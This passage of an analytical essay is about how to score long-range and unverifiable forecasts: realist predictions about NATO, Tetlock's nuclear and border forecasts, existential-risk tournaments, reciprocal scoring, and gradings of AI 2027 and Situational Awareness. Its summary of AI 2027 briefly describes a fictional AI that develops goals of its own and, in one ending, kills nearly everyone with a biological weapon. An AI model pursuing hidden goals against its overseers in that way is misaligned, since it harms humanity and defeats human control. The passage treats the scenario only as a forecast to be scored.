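In 2000 Waltz argued that his expectation had, "in a basic sense", come true, because NATO had become an instrument of American power and no longer guaranteed its members' security against a particular enemy. He had told the US Senate in 1990 that NATO's name might outlast its importance, so he did not invent this defense afterwards. But the defense holds only if NATO no longer mattered, which is hard to reconcile with its 1999 war in Kosovo.

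John Mearsheimer, another realist, argued in *Back to the Future* (1990) that the danger of major crises and war in Europe was "likely to increase markedly" if the Cold War ended and the superpowers withdrew from the continent. He compared the coming decades with the previous 45 years but set no date. Soviet troops left, but a reduced American force stayed, so the full condition never occurred and, strictly speaking, nobody can score the forecast.

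War did return to Europe, in Yugoslavia in 1991 and in Ukraine in 2014. Mearsheimer had expected it to come mainly from rivalry among Europe's great powers, including a Germany that might well want nuclear weapons. Germany has not acquired them, and the Yugoslav wars began with the breakup of a state. A theory centered on nationalism and state collapse would have fit those wars better.

Mearsheimer blamed NATO's eastward expansion for the conflict in Ukraine, and warned in 2015 that the country was going to get "wrecked". Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 was consistent with his warning, but people who blamed Russian imperial ambition had also expected further aggression, so the invasion does little to show which explanation is right.

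Finland's entry into NATO in 2023 roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, and Russia did not respond with force. That counts somewhat against the idea that expansion alone provokes war. A defender of Mearsheimer could reply that Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does, or that Russia's army was already fighting in Ukraine. Both replies are plausible, but they would be more convincing if each side had stated the odds of a Russian military response before Finland joined.

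### The size of rare events

A yes-or-no question about whether war will break out has the same answer for a border clash and a catastrophe if both pass the threshold. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Tetlock and Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, pointed out that most real losses depend on how large an event is, while a yes-or-no question captures only whether it occurs.

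Suppose a region has a 10% chance of war. If war comes, there is a 90% chance that it kills 5,000 people, a 9% chance that it kills 100,000 and a 1% chance that it kills 10 million. The expected toll of a war is 4,500 + 9,000 + 100,000, or 113,500 deaths, and 88% of it comes from the worst case. An analyst who says 10% but overlooks the worst case gives the best possible forecast of whether war will happen, yet underestimates expected deaths about eightfold. Another who says 20% but understands how large wars can get overestimates expected deaths only twofold, despite having a worse expected Brier score.

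Turchin and Korotayev's riot counts have the same limitation. They include any violent clash of more than 100 citizens, so a brawl after a march can add as much to the total as the burning of a city district.

Question writers can add thresholds, such as 100,000 and one million deaths. This helps with moderately large wars but hardly at all with the largest. In the example, the worst case has a total probability of 0.1%. A forecaster who says 0% instead worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.001², or one millionth. The log score would be infinite if the event happened, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 it would not penalize the omission.

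Taleb concludes that people should worry less about forecasting and make themselves robust to extreme events. Tetlock agrees that such events matter enormously but replies that nobody can prepare for everything, so people need probabilities to set priorities. He says their joint paper probably failed to reconcile the two positions.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011) point out in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that large stakes also make small improvements in forecasting valuable. Reducing the chance of a $2 trillion mistake by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $20 million. But no forecasting record of realistic length could show that anyone had achieved such a small reduction.

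## Claims about the distant future and warnings that change the outcome

Nobody could test Waltz's claim about NATO, even roughly, for about two decades, and some structural claims concern a much more distant future. Other questions can never be answered, such as how many people a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Warnings pose a different problem, because officials may believe a warning and prevent the predicted event. In all these cases, a scorer can't simply wait for the outcome and calculate a Brier score.

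### Nuclear powers and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's research on political experts included a small side project that nobody could finish until 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 he asked 34, how likely each country on a list was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted only if it announced that it had the weapons and had carried out a verifiable test. The 1997 group also judged whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

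Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving events that happen in 5 to 25% of cases over 25 years and whose causes scholars already study. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundation. They avoided questions such as who will be US president in 25 years, which no expert could reasonably be expected to answer and which would only confirm that long-range forecasting is hard. They also left out countries such as Iceland that were never likely to build nuclear weapons, because those questions would have been too easy.

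Between a quarter and a third of the forecasters were specialists in the topic, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. "Known share" is the score someone would have received by giving every case the percentage that turned out to be right on average, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Always 0% | Known share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
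|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge didn't help with forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the steps to a nuclear weapon follow from well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable account of when a state will break up.

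One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan held tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so this structural analysis was right, including its dates. Tetlock and colleagues picked out the passage afterwards, but the pattern of forecasts suggests to them that most of the specialists reasoned the same way.

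The large number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The correct answer to the nuclear questions was yes only for India, Pakistan and North Korea, yet the statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases. Specialists who happened to be right about those three countries would look skilled across the whole list. On the other hand, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so careful analysts might do better. In Tetlock's main study, specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. These usually change faster than borders or nuclear status, so the two sets of results are compatible.

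A good long-range score can also depend on luck that nobody can measure. The proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2007 at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on their 10- and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell from this outcome which group was closer to the true risk. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would have been 28% (0.95²⁵).

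One check on long-range forecasts requires no waiting. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A forecaster who gives a border change a 20% chance within five years should therefore give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than the formula requires. A scorer can point this out on the day of the forecast. But a consistent forecaster may still have started from the wrong number, and an analyst who expects the danger to fade has good reason to raise the estimates by less.

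### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another way to avoid the wait is to ask people for short-range and long-range forecasts together, then see who does well on the short ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, did this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about the dangers of AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with some questions looking as far ahead as 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes how accurate their answers were on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

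Superforecasters and specialists in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

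Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
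| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups' equal accuracy overall therefore doesn't mean that they forecast AI equally well.

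### Whose long-range estimates to trust

The institute hoped that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions would indicate whose estimates of catastrophe deserved more trust. But the correlations between that accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

The accurate participants did not favor any particular view of the long-term risks, so a reader who listens only to them will end up with roughly the same estimates as one who listens to everybody. Tetlock and colleagues had the same problem with their 1997 forecasts of nuclear war. The specialists had the better record on proliferation, but they put the chance of a nuclear attack within 100 years at 40%, close to the other forecasters' 42%. Short-range skill may still help with long-range forecasting, but nobody can test that until the outcomes are known.

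Short-range results can be more useful for testing a particular premise. At face value, the AI results favor the specialists' expectations over the superforecasters' by 2.3 to 1 on MATH, 3.5 to 1 on MMLU, 2.2 to 1 on QuALITY and 3.7 to 1 on the Olympiad. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1, but one general advance in AI probably explains all four results, so the evidence is much weaker than that. Someone who thought AI posed little danger because it would advance slowly should now be less confident. Someone who expected fast progress but thought people could control the technology has learned almost nothing from these questions.

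*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that longer-range estimates can give more weight to forecasters with good records. It also concedes that extending this approach to long horizons is an unsolved problem. Such tournaments would probably help most with predicting the speed of AI progress, since that is what the milestones measure, and less with predicting how governments will respond to it.

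### Paying forecasters to predict each other

A prize can't motivate people to predict human extinction correctly, because nobody would be alive to collect it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers of a 2022 forecasting tournament instead rewarded persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters, and correct guesses about what other people would forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring*, by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), describes the last method. Organizers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median.

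Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Three forecasters can each answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all win by answering zero. But if everyone knows that one of them always does serious modeling, and expects such modeling to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing it too.

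The method can also go wrong if forecasters shade their answers toward a bias they expect in the other team, coordinate with a friend on that team, or ignore evidence they think the team hasn't seen. Large teams reduce the last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten questions in early June 2021, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, with answers known on June 30. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcome, another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that winners would be drawn at random. The groups' median error scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, where lower is better. Reciprocal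 scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates. The test is only weak evidence that the method would work for a question about the next century, because it lasted less than a month and participants could look up recent figures for most of the questions.

In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters used the method to estimate how many American lives 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly without communicating, with a correlation of 0.83. Both the ranking and the individual estimates still need to be checked against evidence other than the teams' agreement. Later studies mostly supported the forecasters' low opinion of contact tracing and of bans on large gatherings, but gave weaker support to their top-ranked single policy,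 a strict three-week stay-at-home order.

The forecasters' estimates of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 Americans died that year. For 2021 it was 110,212, but about 317,000 had died by the end of September. A forecaster who privately expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 and knew that colleagues expected about 110,000 would have earned more by agreeing with them. In a later anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their true beliefs, though by only 15% on average.

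The main weakness of reciprocal scoring for structural analysis is that a theorist with an unpopular but correct view would lose money by stating it, and no outcome would show the other team that it was wrong. The method is better suited to getting careful estimates from people who already share a reasonable understanding of the subject.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a market. People give their forecasts one after another, and after each forecast the market may close at random. The market then pays most participants according to the last forecast, because the person who made it has seen all the earlier ones and should know the most. The penalty is the log score that a participant would expect if the last forecast were the true probability. If the last forecast is 80%, the penalty is 0.50 for an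 earlier forecast of 80%, 0.53 for one of 70%, and 0.69 for one of 50%. People therefore have a reason to offer evidence that will convince later participants. However, if everyone shares the same mistaken assumption, the last forecast will reflect it too.

### Letting a later panel decide

Question writers can instead ask people later to judge what happened. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The question avoids a long definition of artificial general intelligence, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

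The Forecasting Research Institute met this problem again in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts that began in 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress and asked what share of the panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post that November, quoted the question and objected that the report had treated a share of panelists as a probability.

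The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can be far from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it by mistake if progress were slower. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share is 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 35%. If the expert instead expected a share of 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress would be only about 5%. An expert who expected the whole panel to recognize what had happened could also answer 23%, but would believe that rapid progress had a 23% chance.

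titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many panelists probably didn't answer the question as written. It came with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. If the authors of the report confused the two questions, some respondents probably did too. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction makes the sentence accurate, but can't recover what each respondent meant.

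The institute had good reasons for asking about the panel. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's answers. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a stubborn panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. He also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18.

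titotal proposes asking separately for the panelist's own probability of rapid progress and for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened. The first answer tells readers what they want to know, and the second shows how far the panelist trusts the panel. This would fix the confusion at the cost of a longer survey. Scorers still couldn't grade the first answer directly, and the panel's verdict in 2030 would still be an opinion. The panel also has to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in that scenario had happened.

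### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Intelligence analysts raised a different objection to scoring when Lehner and colleagues proposed it. If an analyst predicts an event and policymakers act to prevent it, the score would penalize the analyst for a successful warning. The analysts added that they rarely know whether a report influenced a decision, so when a predicted event doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have worked.

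The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but it can reward dishonesty when the forecast affects the outcome, which is worse than an occasional unfair score. Suppose a neighboring country has a 60% chance of attacking if the government takes no precautions and a 10% chance if it does, and the government will act only on a forecast of at least 60%. An analyst who honestly says 60% triggers the precautions and gets an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6², or 0.34. An analyst who says 50% leaves the country unprepared but gets a better score, 0.25.

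In this example, no single number would be accurate once the government heard it. A forecast of 60% reduces the risk to 10%, but a forecast of 10% leaves it at 60%.

Forecasts can also help cause the events they predict. If a respected analyst says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring it down. If a government hears that its neighbor will probably attack, it may mobilize, and the neighbor may then strike first out of fear. In both cases, the analyst would get a good score for predicting an event that the forecast had made more likely.

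Lehner and colleagues answer that researchers can measure the effect instead of assuming it. Raters who don't know how accurate the forecasts were could sort them into those that clearly influenced events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not. If heeded warnings made analysts look worse, the first group would be less accurate, and researchers could adjust for the difference. The forecasts in the ten documents they had scored by then were reasonably well calibrated, so Lehner and colleagues saw no hint of the problem. But eight of the ten came from private publishers, and were probably less likely to change government policy than a secret warning to a president.

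They also point out that a useful early warning often concerns an unlikely event. If an analyst gives each of twenty possible coups a 10% chance and two occur, the other eighteen don't count against the analyst's calibration. This is a good defense of warnings that state a low probability, but it doesn't help an analyst who said an attack was likely if the government then prevented it.

### Forecasts that assume nobody acts

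The analyst in the example could give two risks, 60% if the government takes no precautions and 10% if it does. Neither estimate changes when the government hears it, and officials can compare the two to see how much the analyst expects precautions to reduce the risk. Karger and colleagues recommend asking about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, so that forecasters don't have to guess what crisis might have led the government to adopt it.

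However, only one of the two numbers can be scored in each case. If officials heed the warning, the more important one, the chance of an attack without precautions, can't be scored. The warnings that officials ignore may also differ from those they heed. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance of attack without precautions in each of a series of crises, but the true risk is 80% in half of them and 40% in the other half. If officials have enough information of their own to take precautions in the more dangerous half, the analyst can be scored only on the other half. Attacks will occur in about 40% of those cases, and the analyst will look overconfident even though 60% was the correct average.

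Reciprocal scoring can supply an estimate of what would have happened in the other cases, but that estimate depends on the judgment of the people who make it. A forecast that assumes inaction also needs to define inaction, because governments nearly always do something after a warning. If a diplomatic protest counts as a precaution, almost no such forecast will be scored.

Scorers can also grade predictions of the signs that should come before the event. An analyst who warns of an invasion might predict that the neighbor will move ammunition and field hospitals to the border within a month. If that happens and the government then deters the attack, the analyst still gets credit for predicting the preparations. This works best when the signs appear before anyone can react to the warning. Scorers can't use it to distinguish a planned invasion from a bluff that involves the same preparations,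 so a rival analyst who predicted a bluff should get the same credit.

For the most extreme dangers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe substitutes for long-run outcomes as "elusive" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. A small pandemic, for example, might reveal weaknesses that would make a larger one more likely, or it might frighten governments into fixing them. Forecasters could predict the small pandemic perfectly and still disagree about whether it had raised or lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

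## Scoring published scenarios of AI development

Because a forecast of AI catastrophe cannot be checked without waiting for the catastrophe, some forecasters have published scenarios, which are detailed stories of one possible future. Readers can compare the early parts of a scenario with events years before its ending. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

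The story begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. By early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI that can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals the model. The AI then speeds up AI research so much that its successors surpass the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. After signs that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and, with some luck, keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave figures for much of this, including revenue, computing power and test scores, and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

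### The most likely year and the median year

A scorer of *AI 2027* first has to know what its authors believed. When it was published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that of Eli Lifland, another author, was 2031.

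Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. In early 2026, several newspapers mistakenly compared the old most likely year with new median estimates. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a shift about a year smaller than the one measured from 2027.

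Many details of the story were also less likely than not. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team forced itself to pick specific goals for the AI, though he recalled giving them only a 10 or 20% chance. If the true chance was 20%, reading the passage as a 100% forecast would give an expected Brier score of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step wouldn't have solved this, because the story would have been too calm. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more improbable events, even though critics would have seized on each one.

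The authors also trusted the early chapters more than the late ones. The AI Futures Project starts its role-playing exercises in the story's April 2027 because later periods don't feel "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Scoring the two endings would require a probability for each.

### How the authors arrived at 65%

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the real values of 15 quantities with the scenario's predictions. The quantities covered computing power, test scores, company finances, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For each, the graders estimated a pace of progress, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 50% means that it was half as fast.

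| Quantity | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Valuation is the simplest example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took about six months, so it moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

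The 15 paces have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concern computing power, so that subject would make up almost half of the result. The graders instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%, and they summarized this as about 65%. They chose this method because they saw the main uncertainty as how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. They were grading their own work, so it is some reassurance that the choice lowered their grade.

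Other choices were harder to make fairly. METR, a research organization, measures how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. Progress on this measure was 104% as fast as in a typical AI 2027 trajectory from the authors' model, but 66% as fast as in the curve AI 2027 originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use 66%, because the original curve would have misled readers who relied on it.

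The graders scored the speedup of AI research at only 17% of the predicted pace, mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had believed that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and would soon make it 1.5 times as fast. They later decide that the April 2025 figure was really 1.05 and that the current one is 1.25. The gain is then 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%, if measured from the original starting point, but 0.20, or 67%, if measured from the corrected one.

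### Why a pace is not an accuracy score

A reader can use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes place in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the leap further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

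Unlike a Brier score, a pace does not depend on the author's confidence, so an author who was 95% sure of a date and one who gave it 20% would receive the same pace. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, since one quantity at 150% and another at 50% average 100%, whereas the squared errors in a Brier score only add up. A pace makes sense only if the world is moving along roughly the predicted path, which the graders check first, by judgment.

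A pace below 100% also doesn't mean that the authors were too optimistic about speed, because their median forecasts were later than the story's dates. A milestone that the story placed in mid-2027 was 27 months away at publication. If it arrived in mid-2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median, the pace would be 27/39, or 69%. If it arrived in mid-2031, in line with Lifland's, the pace would be about 36%. So a pace of 65% was close to Kokotajlo's median expectation and much faster than Lifland's. This comparison assumes steady progress, but either man might have expected a fast start followed by unforeseen obstacles.

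### The grades after February 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again and put the pace of AI progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the change from February's grade may come from which predictions were graded. The update dropped the mid-2025 test scores, where the SWE-bench prediction had been far off, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on pace. The difference between the two grades is therefore not a reliable measure of how much AI progress accelerated between February and August.

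Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the AI 2027 scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Anthropic's revenue was also above the $55 billion the scenario gave for the end of the year. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, ahead of those by superforecasters and most AI researchers.

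AI 2027 looks much less accurate on the length of programming tasks AI can complete than it did in February, when progress was matching its typical trajectory. That trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought progress was on track for six hours, a twentieth of that. Even this could be a moderate delay. If the trajectory was doubling every two months by then, a twentyfold shortfall would mean progress was less than nine months behind. But someone who had planned around AI doing three weeks of work unaided would still have been badly wrong.

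### Fifty-three predictions and three denominators

Most of the scenario is prose, which the February graders assessed with comments such as "seems correct" or "broadly accurate" instead of numbers. They concluded that most of these passages were on pace. They called one long description of how companies train AI an easy prediction because it was already true at publication. They also admitted that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario had rivals three to nine months behind. Some wording was too vague to grade. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", and a commenter who had taken this to mean every day or week would have graded it lower.

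An independent tracker, whose operator has no connection to the authors, divides the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each a status. In April 2026 they stood as follows:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The success rate in this table ranges from 51% to 87%, depending on which predictions are counted. The operator counts the first three rows as successes, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody can test yet gives 27 of 44, or 61%. Leaving out the "emerging" ones as well gives 27 of 31, or 87%.

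None of the statuses marks a prediction as wrong. A late prediction is "behind" however late it gets, so the number of confirmed predictions will tend to rise even if the scenario fails in important ways. Early counts are also biased toward success, because a prediction for 2027 that comes true in 2026 counts at once as "ahead", while one that is going to fail can remain undecided until its deadline. The fairest success rate would include every prediction whose deadline has passed, and those that hadn't come true by then should count as misses.

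The operator considers 51% broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's 65%, but the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a speed. If every event in the story happened at 65% of the predicted pace, a strict grader would mark every dated prediction as missed.

The tracker's operator uses AI agents to collect evidence, personally approves each status change, and hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about AI safety. That hope is no reason to reject the grades, but two people who hope for opposite results should grade the borderline cases separately.

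### Capabilities and politics

The tracker's operator sees most predictions about AI capabilities running behind the scenario's schedule and those about safety, security and governance running ahead of it. The main example of an early development is Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The report came about a year before the scenario's AI reaches that level. Another example is closer cooperation between the Defense Department and the leading AI company. FutureSearch draws the same parallel but warns that a story's accuracy is hard to measure.

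Nardo (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *Forecasting alpha is running out* on December 1, judging that the technical forecasts were roughly on track and the political ones had done worse. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects and concentrates its computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The AI Futures Project had already called this chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. The scenario was more accurate about China's technical position. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and an analysis cited by the graders found a gap of about seven months.

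The two verdicts disagree partly because they sort the predictions differently. Finding software flaws is a capability, and counting it as one instead of as security weakens the tracker's pattern. The verdicts also treat timing differently. Many of the technical predictions described the right development but dated it too early. The tracker marks these as "behind", while Nardo accepts them as roughly right. The predicted merger of China's AI projects, by contrast, hasn't happened at all.

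Nardo finds the same weakness in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021. It correctly described chatbots that write out their reasoning, and training runs costing over $100 million. But Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs. He has since said he was basically wrong about propaganda, and the internet did not split that way. Two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample. Nardo plausibly suggests that the technical predictions were more accurate than the political ones because forecasters can extend a steady trend in computing power or test scores, but have no such trend for predicting whether rival Chinese companies will merge.

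The largest error in the August grading was in the prediction about public opinion, which the graders checked against a survey of Americans' main concerns. They suspect that the survey missed a real increase in attention to AI. They may be right, but they had chosen the survey themselves, and a grader who replaces a measure after a bad result should report the results from both measures.

Since August, the group has also narrowed what its own forecasts cover by assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This avoids guessing what politicians will do, but it makes the forecasts conditional. If a government slows AI down, a late milestone will no longer count against the group's forecasts.

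With advice from the AI 2027 team, Metaculus has turned parts of the scenario into forecasting questions on capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight. These questions attach scorable probabilities to the political claims, which the story itself does not do.

### Eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government would take over the effort. A scorecard two years later graded eight of the essay's main predictions:

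| Prediction | Grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI surpasses college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the recent rate | On track |
| Investment grows toward a trillion dollars | On track, exceeded |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A formal US government AGI project by 2027–2028 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion, 2027–2029 | Too early |
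| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage, 2030s | Too early |

Three of the eight claims succeeded, or three of the four that were settled. The one settled failure was Aschenbrenner's claim that open models would fade, since Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. But if he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, the claim was right and the record becomes four out of four. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it. A commenter replied that the gap was still large enough to justify an arms race. The grader had also said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models would reopen the verdict.

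The table omits two weaker claims. AI revenue was behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, and progress had not felt like the shocking leap that Aschenbrenner described. Counting both as misses would reduce the record to three out of six. The revenue grade may already be out of date, depending on which companies the sketch was meant to cover, since Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July.

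### Forecasters who gave numbers in advance

Participants in a survey by the website AI Digest gave numbers at the start of 2025, which prevented most of these arguments over wording. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
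|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
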